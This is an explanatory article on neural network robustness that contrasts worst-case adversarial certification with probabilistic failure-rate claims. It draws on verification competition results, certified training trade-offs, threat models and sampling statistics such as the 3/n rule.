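# Worst-case adversaries and random perturbations in claims about neural network robustness

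## Two ways to say that a network is robust

A neural network is a trained function that maps inputs, such as images or sensor readings, to outputs, such as labels or steering commands. A network is robust if its outputs stay correct when the inputs change slightly. Image classifiers with good test results often lack this property. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described inputs that look the same as ordinary examples but that the network misclassifies. Researchers now call such inputs adversarial examples.

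People who claim that a network is robust may mean that no change to its input within a stated limit makes it fail, or that random changes within that limit rarely do. An attacker can study the network and search for a change that breaks it, while electronic noise in a camera produces such a change only by chance.

### The parts of a robustness claim

A classifier is a network that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a very small classifier might label images of two grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It adds the two values and outputs "light" if the sum is above 0.85, and "dark" otherwise. In the clean image, the one before any change, both pixels have a brightness of 0.5. The classifier correctly labels this image "light".

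The *property* is the condition that the output has to meet, here that the label is "light". Properties can also apply to outputs other than image labels. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each of ten properties covers a range of positions, headings and speeds, and a violation corresponds to steering that causes a collision.

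The *perturbation set* contains all changes to the input that the claim covers. Suppose an image has two pixels, both with value 0.5, and each may change by at most 0.1. The reachable images then fill a square, with both pixels between 0.4 and 0.6. This square is a *norm ball*, the set of all points within a radius ε of a centre. The ball's shape depends on the definition of distance. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm), the ball is a square or, for larger images, a high-dimensional cube. Straight-line distance (the L2 norm) gives a disc or, for larger images, a round ball.

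The *error set* consists of all inputs on which the network violates the property. In the example, these are the images whose brightness sums to 0.85 or less, which form a small triangle in the darkest corner of the square.

The *input model* is the probability distribution used to model the random changes. The simplest is uniform, with every point of the square equally likely. The *violation rate* is the probability, under the input model, that an input lands in the error set. With a uniform model, it is the fraction of the square's area that the error set covers. The triangle has area 0.00125 and the square has area 0.04, so the violation rate is 1 in 32, or about 3.1%.

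### The two claims as formulas

Write *x* for the clean image, *S* for the perturbation set and *E* for the error set. The worst-case claim is

$$x+\delta \notin E \quad \text{for every } \delta \in S.$$

When it holds, the network has *adversarial robustness* at *x*, and a proof of it is a *worst-case certificate*. The probabilistic claim needs two further ingredients, an input model μ and a tolerance *p*:

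$$\Pr_{\delta \sim \mu}\,(x+\delta \in E) \;\le\; p.$$

*Probabilistic robustness* means either one minus the violation rate or the requirement that this value exceed a threshold. In the two-pixel example, the worst-case claim is false because darkening both pixels by 0.1 lowers the sum to 0.8. The probabilistic claim is true for a tolerance of 5% and false for a tolerance of 1%.

Published definitions differ on what counts as a failure. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compare the network's output on the perturbed image with the true label. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) compares it with the network's own output on the clean image. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, and still does under any amount of noise, its robustness on that picture is zero by the true-label definition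 and perfect by Zhao's. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the paper uses.

### Why the implication runs only one way

The worst-case claim implies the probabilistic claim with *p* = 0 for any input model that stays inside the perturbation set. If no reachable image lies in the error set, and the input model gives all its probability to reachable images, then the probability of an error is zero. Wang and colleagues likewise prove that, averaged over a whole data distribution, the adversarial score never exceeds the probabilistic score.

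Gaussian noise, a common choice of input model, is unbounded, so a few draws will fall outside any norm ball. The certificate doesn't cover those draws, but it still guarantees that the violation rate is at most the probability of a draw falling outside the certified ball. If one draw in a thousand does, the rate is at most 0.1%. Definitions in the literature usually avoid this problem by truncating the distribution at the edge of the ball.

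The converse fails, as the two-pixel example showed for *p* = 5%, and it fails even for *p* = 0. If we lower the classifier's threshold from 0.85 to 0.8, the only image in the square still classified as "dark" is the corner, where both pixels are exactly 0.4. A single point has no area, so the violation rate under the uniform model is exactly zero. An attacker who darkens both pixels as far as the limit allows still succeeds. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) states more generally that under any distribution with a density, single points, countable sets and straight lines in the plane all have probability zero.

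Such an error set can even contain points arbitrarily close to every input. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* suggested this as a possible explanation of adversarial examples, which might be extremely improbable and yet dense, like the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the analogy with a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative but is wrong on every rational number. A random real number is irrational with probability one, so the classifier is right with probability one, even though every input has errors arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin did not find this explanation sufficient, since the analogy gives no reason why a deep network should learn such a strange rule.

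Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, describe the gap using the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does. The worst-case adversary achieves the supremum, the least upper bound of the loss over all perturbations. A probabilistic requirement with zero tolerance controls only the essential supremum, a bound that the loss may exceed on a set of perturbations with probability zero. Webb and colleagues equate a violation probability of exactly zero with a formally verifiable network, which is slightly too strong because violations may still exist within such a set.

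Most real networks compute continuous functions, so if a wrong label strictly outscores the right one at some point, it also does so in a small region of positive volume around that point. If inputs are drawn uniformly, a violation rate of exactly zero therefore means that the only possible failures are ties, like the corner image above. Digital images also take finitely many values, so even a single bad image has some probability, though it may be very small. Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, can have over 10<sup>200</sup> neighbours within the allowed distance. If only one of them is misclassified, the violation rate is below 10<sup>−200</sup>.

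More often, the violation rate is zero because the input model leaves out part of the perturbation set. With the earlier threshold of 0.85, for example, if the noise disturbs only one pixel at a time, the sum never falls below 0.9 and the violation rate is zero. An adversary who can change both pixels can still reach the triangle of errors.

Robey and colleagues train networks to keep the violation rate around each training image below a tolerance. In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) showed that this objective doesn't penalize a network for misclassifying a training image if it classifies most of the image's perturbations correctly, because the clean image is only a single point. They construct a classifier with zero loss in which a thin spike of the wrong label reaches exactly to a data point, and they correct the objective by adding a separate penalty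 for errors on clean images. The worst-case claim doesn't require this correction when predictions are judged against the true label, because "no change" is one of the changes in the set.

Wang and colleagues connect the two claims by considering the lowest probabilistic robustness over a family of input models. If the family contains every distribution on the perturbation set, including those that put all their probability on one point, this lowest value equals adversarial robustness. A worst-case adversary is therefore, in effect, a random process whose distribution the attacker chooses.

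### Two levels of averaging

Everything so far concerned one image. Published scores cover many, and probability can enter twice: in the choice of the clean image and in the choice of the perturbation. Test-set robust accuracy averages over clean images but takes the worst case over perturbations. Probabilistic robustness for a whole test set averages over both. With *y* for the true label, *f* for the network, and **1** for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the two scores are

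$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\,\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\Big).$$

A robust accuracy of 60% therefore means that, for 60% of the test images, no allowed perturbation causes an error.

| Treatment of perturbations | Result for one clean image | Average over clean images |
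|---|---|---|
| None | Correct or incorrect | Ordinary test accuracy |
| Worst case | Adversarial robustness: yes or no | Robust accuracy: share of images with no failure in the set |
| Average | Probabilistic robustness: a number from 0 to 1 | Mean probabilistic robustness |
| Tolerance *p* | Violation rate at most *p*: yes or no | Share of images whose violation rate is at most *p* |

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) averages over both. It tests classifiers on 75 corruptions (15 types, each at five levels of severity) that approximate the conditions in which cameras are used. The score of Robey and colleagues, which includes a tolerance level, belongs in the last row.

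These scores can differ sharply. If ten test images each have a violation rate of 1%, mean probabilistic robustness is 99%, but robust accuracy is zero because every image has some failure nearby. If instead nine of the images have no failures and the tenth has a violation rate of 10%, the mean is still 99%, but robust accuracy is 90%. At a tolerance of 2%, the share of acceptable images is 100% in the first case and 90% in the second, so this score ranks the two cases in the opposite order from robust accuracy.

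Robust accuracy is also harder to measure than its definition suggests, because an attack can miss failures that exist. Mu and Lim explain that accuracy under a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the share of images with a certificate is a lower bound. They add that the gap is often substantial.

Both averages depend on the clean images, and using worst-case perturbations does not remove this dependence. If the test set does not match the *operational profile*, the distribution of conditions and inputs that the system encounters in use, then a robust accuracy of 60% on the test set may not hold on the road or in the clinic.

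A claim can be about the worst case even when the method behind it uses randomness. Many attacks start their search from a random point but still look for the worst perturbation. Zhao makes the same point about randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an input. The technique aims to certify a radius within which no adversarial example exists, so the result is a worst-case claim.

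### What verifiers return

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a claim about a network. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call it sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples genuine, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. Such programs usually search for a violation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) then means that the property holds for every input in the set, and "satisfiable" (SAT) comes with an input that violates it. In practice, a verifier can run out of time before it reaches either answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical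 task as a digit classifier, one image, a radius ε and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The organisers check counterexamples by running them through the network.

A quantitative verifier returns a count, a volume or a probability. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) counts the inputs that satisfy a given property, such as being misclassified. Dividing this count by the number of possible inputs gives the probability that a uniformly random input satisfies the property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses the running example of a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output should never be negative. A yes-or-no verifier answers SAT and can give the input (1, 0), where the output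 is −5, as a counterexample, but this doesn't show how common violations are. The counting algorithm keeps halving the input square until each piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, then adds up the unsafe pieces. On a grid with steps of 0.01, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, a violation rate of 87.7%.

Other tools handle input models that are not uniform. Boetius and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the violation probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output, and *BaB-prob* (2025) determines whether that probability reaches a required threshold. Given the input model, these results hold with certainty, whereas results from sampling hold with a stated level of confidence. A probabilistic claim can thus have a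 proof as strict as any worst-case certificate, even though the claim allows a known amount of failure.

### Which claim answers which threat

A *threat model* specifies what can change the input, by how much, with what knowledge of the network and for what purpose. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) treats the network as the system under test and the adversary as its environment. It distinguishes adversaries that know the network's parameters from those that can only submit inputs and observe the answers. A *worst-case adversary* uses knowledge of the network to choose inputs to make it fail. Under a *random-nature threat model*, inputs come from a distribution that does not depend on where the network fails.

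Zhao pairs adversarial robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety. Wang and colleagues differ slightly, counting an attacker who only tries random noise among the threats that a probability can describe. The question is which kind of robustness claim applies to which threat, and to what extent evidence for one kind is still useful when the threat calls for the other.

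## The case for worst-case certification

The case for worst-case certificates comes from computer security, where a system must withstand people who look for the one input that breaks it. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, set out the reasoning for cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and approve transactions. Researchers kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after their publication, even though a typical protocol has only two to five messages.

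Anderson and Needham contrast two imaginary computers. Murphy's computer, named after the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, fails by accident. Satan's computer gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Protocol designers assume they are programming Satan's computer, because an opponent may control the connection and alter or block any message on it. Attacks of this kind have cost the satellite television industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

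A bank fraud described in the same paper shows how much a safety assessment depends on whether errors are assumed to be random or chosen by an attacker. One of Britain's largest banks stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could work while the mainframe was busy at night. The encryption did not tie the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could write someone else's account number onto his own card and withdraw the victim's money with his own PIN. Random damage to a magnetic strip would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another and leave the rest intact, so the system would have looked very safe in a test with random errors. The criminal could make this change whenever he liked, and he taught others to do it.

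### From a chosen input to an empty error set

For a neural network, the argument has four steps:

1. The developer trains and releases the network, which fixes its error set.
2. The attacker then chooses a perturbation from the perturbation set, using whatever they know about the network.
3. If any perturbation in the set leads to an error, the attacker can submit exactly that input. Its probability under an input model is irrelevant, because the attacker does not draw inputs from that model.
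4. Only a perturbation set that contains no errors therefore rules out the attack.

On any one image, the attacker's best success rate is therefore either 100% or zero. In the two-pixel example, the developer could shrink the error triangle until noise hits it once in a million draws instead of once in 32, and an attacker who darkens both pixels would still succeed every time. An input that works once can work again, and other people can copy it, as with the bank cards.

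The argument depends on the assumption that the attacker will find any failure that exists. An attacker guessing at random would be no more likely than noise to hit a single bad image among 10<sup>200</sup>, but one who knows the network's parameters can calculate how each pixel should change to make an error more likely. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in that direction and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. The developer also cannot know which search methods people will invent after the release. The argument is weaker when attackers know little about the network or have to act before the developer trains it.

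### What a proof adds to a failed search

Developers can attack their own network and report that they found no failures, but such reports have a poor record. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites three papers that together showed 18 proposed defences to be less robust than their inventors had reported. It also describes a warning sign called "hardness inversion", in which a network appears more robust against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. For example, a paper may report greater robustness against attackers who know all the parameters than against attackers who can only submit inputs. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means the search for failures was incomplete.

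Cryptographic protocols have a similar history. Anderson and Needham report that a serious flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for 12 years, and another, in a protocol Needham had helped to design, for 17. Checking a design against every known type of attack doesn't protect it from a new one. A valid proof of a network's robustness covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within the perturbation set.

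The 2026 verification competition VNN-COMP included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then tries a quick proof. One benchmark contained failures that its designers had hidden from such attacks. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple found none of them, while the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found 45. The benchmark's networks are artificial, so the result shows that a search can miss failures, but not how often this happens in practice.

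On more ordinary networks, the attack does much better. On 200 tasks with classifiers of small photographs (the CIFAR-100 dataset), SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 failures. On a similar benchmark, TinyImageNet, SuperSimple found 35 and the best tool found 39. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN differ more on the 167 CIFAR-100 tasks where the attack found nothing. α,β-CROWN proved that 127 of these had no failure, which no number of failed attacks could establish.

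Verifiers are also programs and can have bugs. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once and NeuralSAT 94 times. Errors can also be difficult to detect. On a benchmark of 200 tasks with small vision transformers, ACT reported a proof for every task, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123. No other tool produced a counterexample to any of ACT's proofs. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the tasks for which they could find an attack, and they warn that the remaining tasks may not expose faulty verifiers.

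Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but networks compute with rounded ones, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels may receive different labels on different hardware. The organisers settled such cases by running every counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible, but that they still depend on the implementation. As a longer-term goal, they want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

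### Why verification is hard

Certification can require an enormous amount of computation. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing robustness within a norm ball is NP-hard in general. This holds even for networks built from ReLU units, the most common type, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A benchmark in the competition illustrates the reason by turning logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems into ReLU networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such puzzle in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

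To translate a puzzle into a network, let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, one ReLU unit can compute

$$\max\big(0,\;1-a-b-(1-c)\big).$$

When the inputs are 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs such as 0.5 have no meaning in the puzzle, so the network has a second output to detect them. For each variable, two more units compute max(0, *x*) − 2 max(0, *x* − ½), which is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second output zero. A verifier that quickly decided every question about every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

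NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases and does not rule out success on particular networks. Four of the tools solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, some of which had as many as 100 variables.

The leading tools combine two techniques. Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. In the two-pixel example, each pixel has a brightness of at least 0.4, so the sum is at least 0.8. If the threshold were 0.75, this calculation alone would prove that the label is always "light". When the range is too wide to settle the question, the tool uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into smaller cases, such as one in which a certain ReLU unit outputs zero and one in which it doesn't, and calculates new bounds for each. Every split can double the number of cases, which is why the computation can become so large.

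The difficulty of proving a property of a network depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they give the same outputs but have more units that could be either on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verifiers have improved quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools and had 16 benchmarks in its main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

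Nearly a third of these tasks come from a single benchmark with very small networks, safeNLP, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Its success rate on the rest was 91%. The results for individual benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues, vary much more:

| Benchmark | Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
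| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million parameters, about 150,000 inputs | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million parameters, 9,408 inputs | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 3,072 inputs | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers (photographs) | about 70,000 parameters, 3,072 inputs | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

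The ACAS Xu tasks once took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them with a limit of about two minutes per task. The VGGNet-16 result shows that a verifier can work on a network with 138 million parameters, but some of those tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, and the tasks allow each pixel to change by only 1/255 of the brightness range. But the designers of the last three benchmarks removed the tasks that a simple method could already prove, so the number of undecided cases overstates how hard an average image is to verify. Randomised smoothing can be used on larger networks, but it certifies a noise-averaged version of the classifier.

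### The cost in accuracy

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by optimizing it to produce outputs that are easy to bound. This usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues include six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with a state-of-the-art certified training method. Four of them classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on which ordinary networks easily exceed 90% accuracy.

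| Largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Images with a certificate | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

A network certified against changes of up to 8/255 can therefore mislabel more than four in ten unaltered images. The time limit also makes networks harder to compare. At 2/255, the standard network is certified on more images than the wide one. But if every undecided image were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so it is unclear which is more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 tasks ran out of time at 1,000 seconds each, which used almost 35 days of computation without producing an answer.

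### Whether the perturbation set matches a real attack

The most important criticism from within security is that these guarantees may cover the wrong inputs. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example by who supplied it: it is any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. It doesn't have to resemble an input that the network classifies correctly. They describe attackers by their goal, their knowledge and the actions open to them. An attacker's goal may be one particular wrong label or any wrong label. Their knowledge may be complete or limited to the network's answers to their queries. For the allowed actions, they distinguish five cases:

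| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no human can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a human | A disguise that gets a banned person past both face recognition and guards |
| Any input with the required content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
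| Any input | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most papers on defences assume that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm ball. This setting is closest to the one for which Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example. People who watch an illegal stream don't mind if the picture has an obvious border, and spammers design their images from scratch. Norm balls also match human perception poorly. People hardly notice when an image shifts sideways by one pixel, but individual pixel values usually change a lot.

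Researchers often motivate their work with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could simply knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because some blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a classifier with better protection against tiny changes is preferable if it makes more mistakes on unaltered signs. This objection applies directly to certified networks, because certified training reduces accuracy.

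A defender of certification can reply that the criticism applies to the perturbation set, not to the demand for a worst-case guarantee. In all five cases, the attacker submits whatever works. The pirate who streams the boxing match tries different crops until one gets past the filter, so a low failure rate on random crops would do little to reassure the broadcaster. On this view, researchers should prove the same kind of guarantee for a better perturbation set.

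Verifiers can already do this to some extent. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, a second neural network shears images of digits to varying degrees, and six tools solved all 72 tasks. In another, MetaRoom, the set approximates what a robot's camera sees when it moves slightly. For the safeNLP benchmark, the designers took sentences, generated variants of each with the same meaning, and converted the variants into lists of numbers. Verifiers then check the smallest box that contains them all.

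These examples also show the limits of the reply. The MetaRoom movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A safeNLP box may leave out a rephrasing that the designers did not generate, and it contains points that do not correspond to any sentence. A proof could therefore fail to cover a real attack, and some of the 662 failures that α,β-CROWN found may be impossible to trigger with real text. No formula captures "still clearly the same boxing match", so the relevance of a certificate depends on how well the formula used instead approximates it.

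Anderson and Needham describe a fraud against an electricity supplier whose customers bought tokens for prepayment meters. The system protected the amount of credit on a token but not the code for the price per unit, so people could make tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent, which kept a meter running almost for ever. A proof that nobody could alter the credit would have been correct but would not have prevented the fraud.

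The reply has a deeper problem when attackers can choose the starting input. If they can submit any photograph, they can look for one that the network already gets wrong, so the worst-case claim is false for every classifier that makes ordinary mistakes. Worst-case reasoning still applies, but it now implies that the rest of the system must remain safe when the classifier is wrong, as a self-driving car must when a stop sign is missing. A certificate for the classifier is most useful when the attacker has to start from an input that someone else supplied and really is limited in how they can change it.

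### Worst-case questions about sampled inputs

Even with a suitable perturbation set, a certificate normally covers only the area around one known input, so proofs for 10,000 test images don't directly establish anything about a new image. Some researchers have tried to certify a network across all inputs at once. Since no network can be robust at the boundary between two labels, they require robustness only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Exact methods for this have so far worked only for networks with a few hundred parameters.

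Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, replace the exact claim with a probabilistic one. They draw a large sample of inputs from the data distribution. For each input, they record the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different label, as measured by an attack or a verifier. They then choose a confidence threshold *c* and a distance *r*, and check whether any sampled input has a confidence of at least *c* but a different label closer than *r*. If there is none, then for a new input *X*

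$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{distance}(X)<r \;\big|\; \mathrm{confidence}(X)\ge c\big) \;<\; \frac{\eta}{m}.$$

The probability η is chosen so that the sample very likely contains a point from every relevant region with probability at least η, and *m* is a lower limit on the share of inputs that reach the confidence threshold. With η = 0.0001 and *m* = 0.01, fewer than 1% of sufficiently confident predictions have a different label within distance *r*. This guarantee holds with 99% confidence and requires 989,534 sampled images.

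This sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, labels or parameters, because the method reduces every input to two numbers, its confidence and its distance. If researchers fixed *c* and *r* in advance, about 46,000 images would be enough to find a region of probability 0.0001 with 99% confidence. The larger sample lets them check every combination of *c* and *r* afterwards.

The method thus samples starting inputs at random and considers the worst-case perturbation of each. Its guarantee suits defense against an attacker who has to alter whatever image comes along, but an attacker who can choose the starting image can look for the remaining 1%. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the highest confidence levels, because too few sampled inputs reach them.

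The strength of the guarantee depends on how Blohm and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest failure. They used a formal tool on networks with up to 1.7 million parameters, but relied on PGD for the largest network, which has 9.5 million. PGD is an attack that can miss the nearest failure, so the guarantee for that network covers only failures that PGD can find.

The sample must also come from the right distribution. If event probabilities differ by up to Λ between the sampled and real distributions, the limit rises from η/*m* to (η + Λ)/(*m* − Λ). With the values above, a difference of 0.1 percentage points raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. At 0.5 percentage points the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer excludes anything.

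Blohm and colleagues could not draw fresh images from the true distribution, so they added Gaussian noise to existing ones. They then checked the guarantees on separate test images. The results agreed with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs. That left 19 violations, when about two would be expected at 99% confidence. Most of the violations were slight, and several came from the same portion of the data, which suggests that the noisy images did not represent the real ones well enough.

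## The case for a failure probability

If sensor noise, dust and changing light are the only threats, a network that rarely fails may be good enough, even if an attacker could find an input that breaks it. Advocates of probabilistic robustness also argue that a failure rate shows how bad a flawed network is, which a yes-or-no answer does not. They add that anyone who can run a network can estimate its failure rate, even if the network is too large to verify.

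### Acceptable risk

Engineers already express the reliability of safety-critical equipment as a number. Zhao's examples are flight control software, which runs continuously and so has a failure rate per unit of time, and a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, which has a probability of failure per demand. Safety standards set limits on these numbers.

A violation rate can be used in this kind of calculation. Suppose a car's camera takes 30 images per second and noise causes a misclassification once in a billion images. The network misclassifies one image about every 9,300 hours of driving. Whether this is acceptable depends on the rest of the car, which might compare each image with the previous ones. Zhao therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, and the network's failure rate as one piece of evidence about it.

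Webb and colleagues consider a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. They think training such a network never to make a mistake is almost certainly infeasible, and they doubt that anyone could verify even a perfect one. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to release the car. Webb and colleagues argue that for most applications it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below an acceptable level. Baluta and colleagues add that training is a random process, so it is no surprise that some inputs fail, and they want to know whether enough fail to matter.

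Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that without an attacker, the usual worst-case claim is too strong in one way and too weak in another. It is too strong because a single failure refutes it, even one that real conditions would almost never produce. It is too weak because it covers only the surroundings of the inputs that someone chose to check. They propose to draw two inputs *x* and *x*′ from the distribution that the network meets in use, and to require that

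$$\Pr\big(\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le k\,\|x'-x\| \;\big|\; \|x'-x\|\le\delta\big)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon.$$

Here *f* gives the network's output scores. If two random inputs lie within δ of each other, the distance between their outputs should be at most *k* times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε.

To check this, Mangal and colleagues analyse two copies of the network side by side. They compute a region that contains every violating pair of inputs, then sample within it to estimate the probability of a violation. They had not yet tested this algorithm when they published it. Images pose a difficulty because two independent photographs are almost never within a tiny distance of each other. Most of the estimators that Zhao lists instead start from one image and consider random changes to it.

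### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

A yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer for a network that fails on one image in 10<sup>200</sup> as for one that fails on most images. Marzari and colleagues show why this matters with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks. The system recommends the action with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. 34 of the networks violate this property, and a developer who wants to choose or repair one needs to know how often each fails.

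Marzari and colleagues computed ranges for the violation rates of five of these networks, each with at least 99% confidence. The range was 0.45% to 5.01% for one network and 2.35% to 5.22% for another. These results show that failures fill a substantial part of the input region. But all five ranges overlap, so they don't establish which network is safest.

A violation rate can also reveal trends that certificates miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier while a certified training method made it more robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. The violation rate for perturbations of up to 0.2 also fell, but the rate for perturbations of up to 0.3 began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. The certification method ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, so it could not have revealed either trend.

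### Plain sampling and the 3/*n* rule

The simplest estimator draws *n* inputs from the input model, runs the network on each and counts the failures. If failures are rare, the count may well be zero, but this doesn't mean that the rate is zero. With a true rate of *p*, the probability that *n* independent draws contain no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This probability equals 5% when

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

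If the failure rate were above 3/*n*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* draws would be below 5%. Someone who sees none can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/*n*. In the two-pixel example, where the true rate is 3.1%, 100 draws contain no failure only about 4% of the time.

The rule requires only that the draws are independent and come from the input model, so it holds for any architecture and any number of pixels or parameters. This advantage over proofs has shrunk since Webb and colleagues wrote in 2018, because verifiers have improved. But verifiers in the 2026 competition still left many tasks undecided even for small vision transformers, and running such a network on random draws is easy.

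Small samples support only weak claims. Mu and Lim point out that Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image, and zero failures in 100 draws are compatible with rates of up to 3%. Mu and Lim recommend an exact binomial test. After *k* failures in *n* draws, the test computes how probable *k* or fewer failures would be if the rate were at the acceptable limit κ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\kappa^i(1-\kappa)^{n-i}.$$

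If the result is at most 5%, the tester can conclude that the rate is below κ. With *k* = 0, this is the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule. Mu and Lim warn that common approximations to the test can mislead when the sample is small or the rate is close to zero.

To support a target of one failure in a billion, the rule requires about 3 billion draws without a failure. If one draw fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion. Measuring a rate of one in a billion to within about 10%, rather than just setting an upper limit, takes around 100 billion draws, because the sample must contain about 100 failures.

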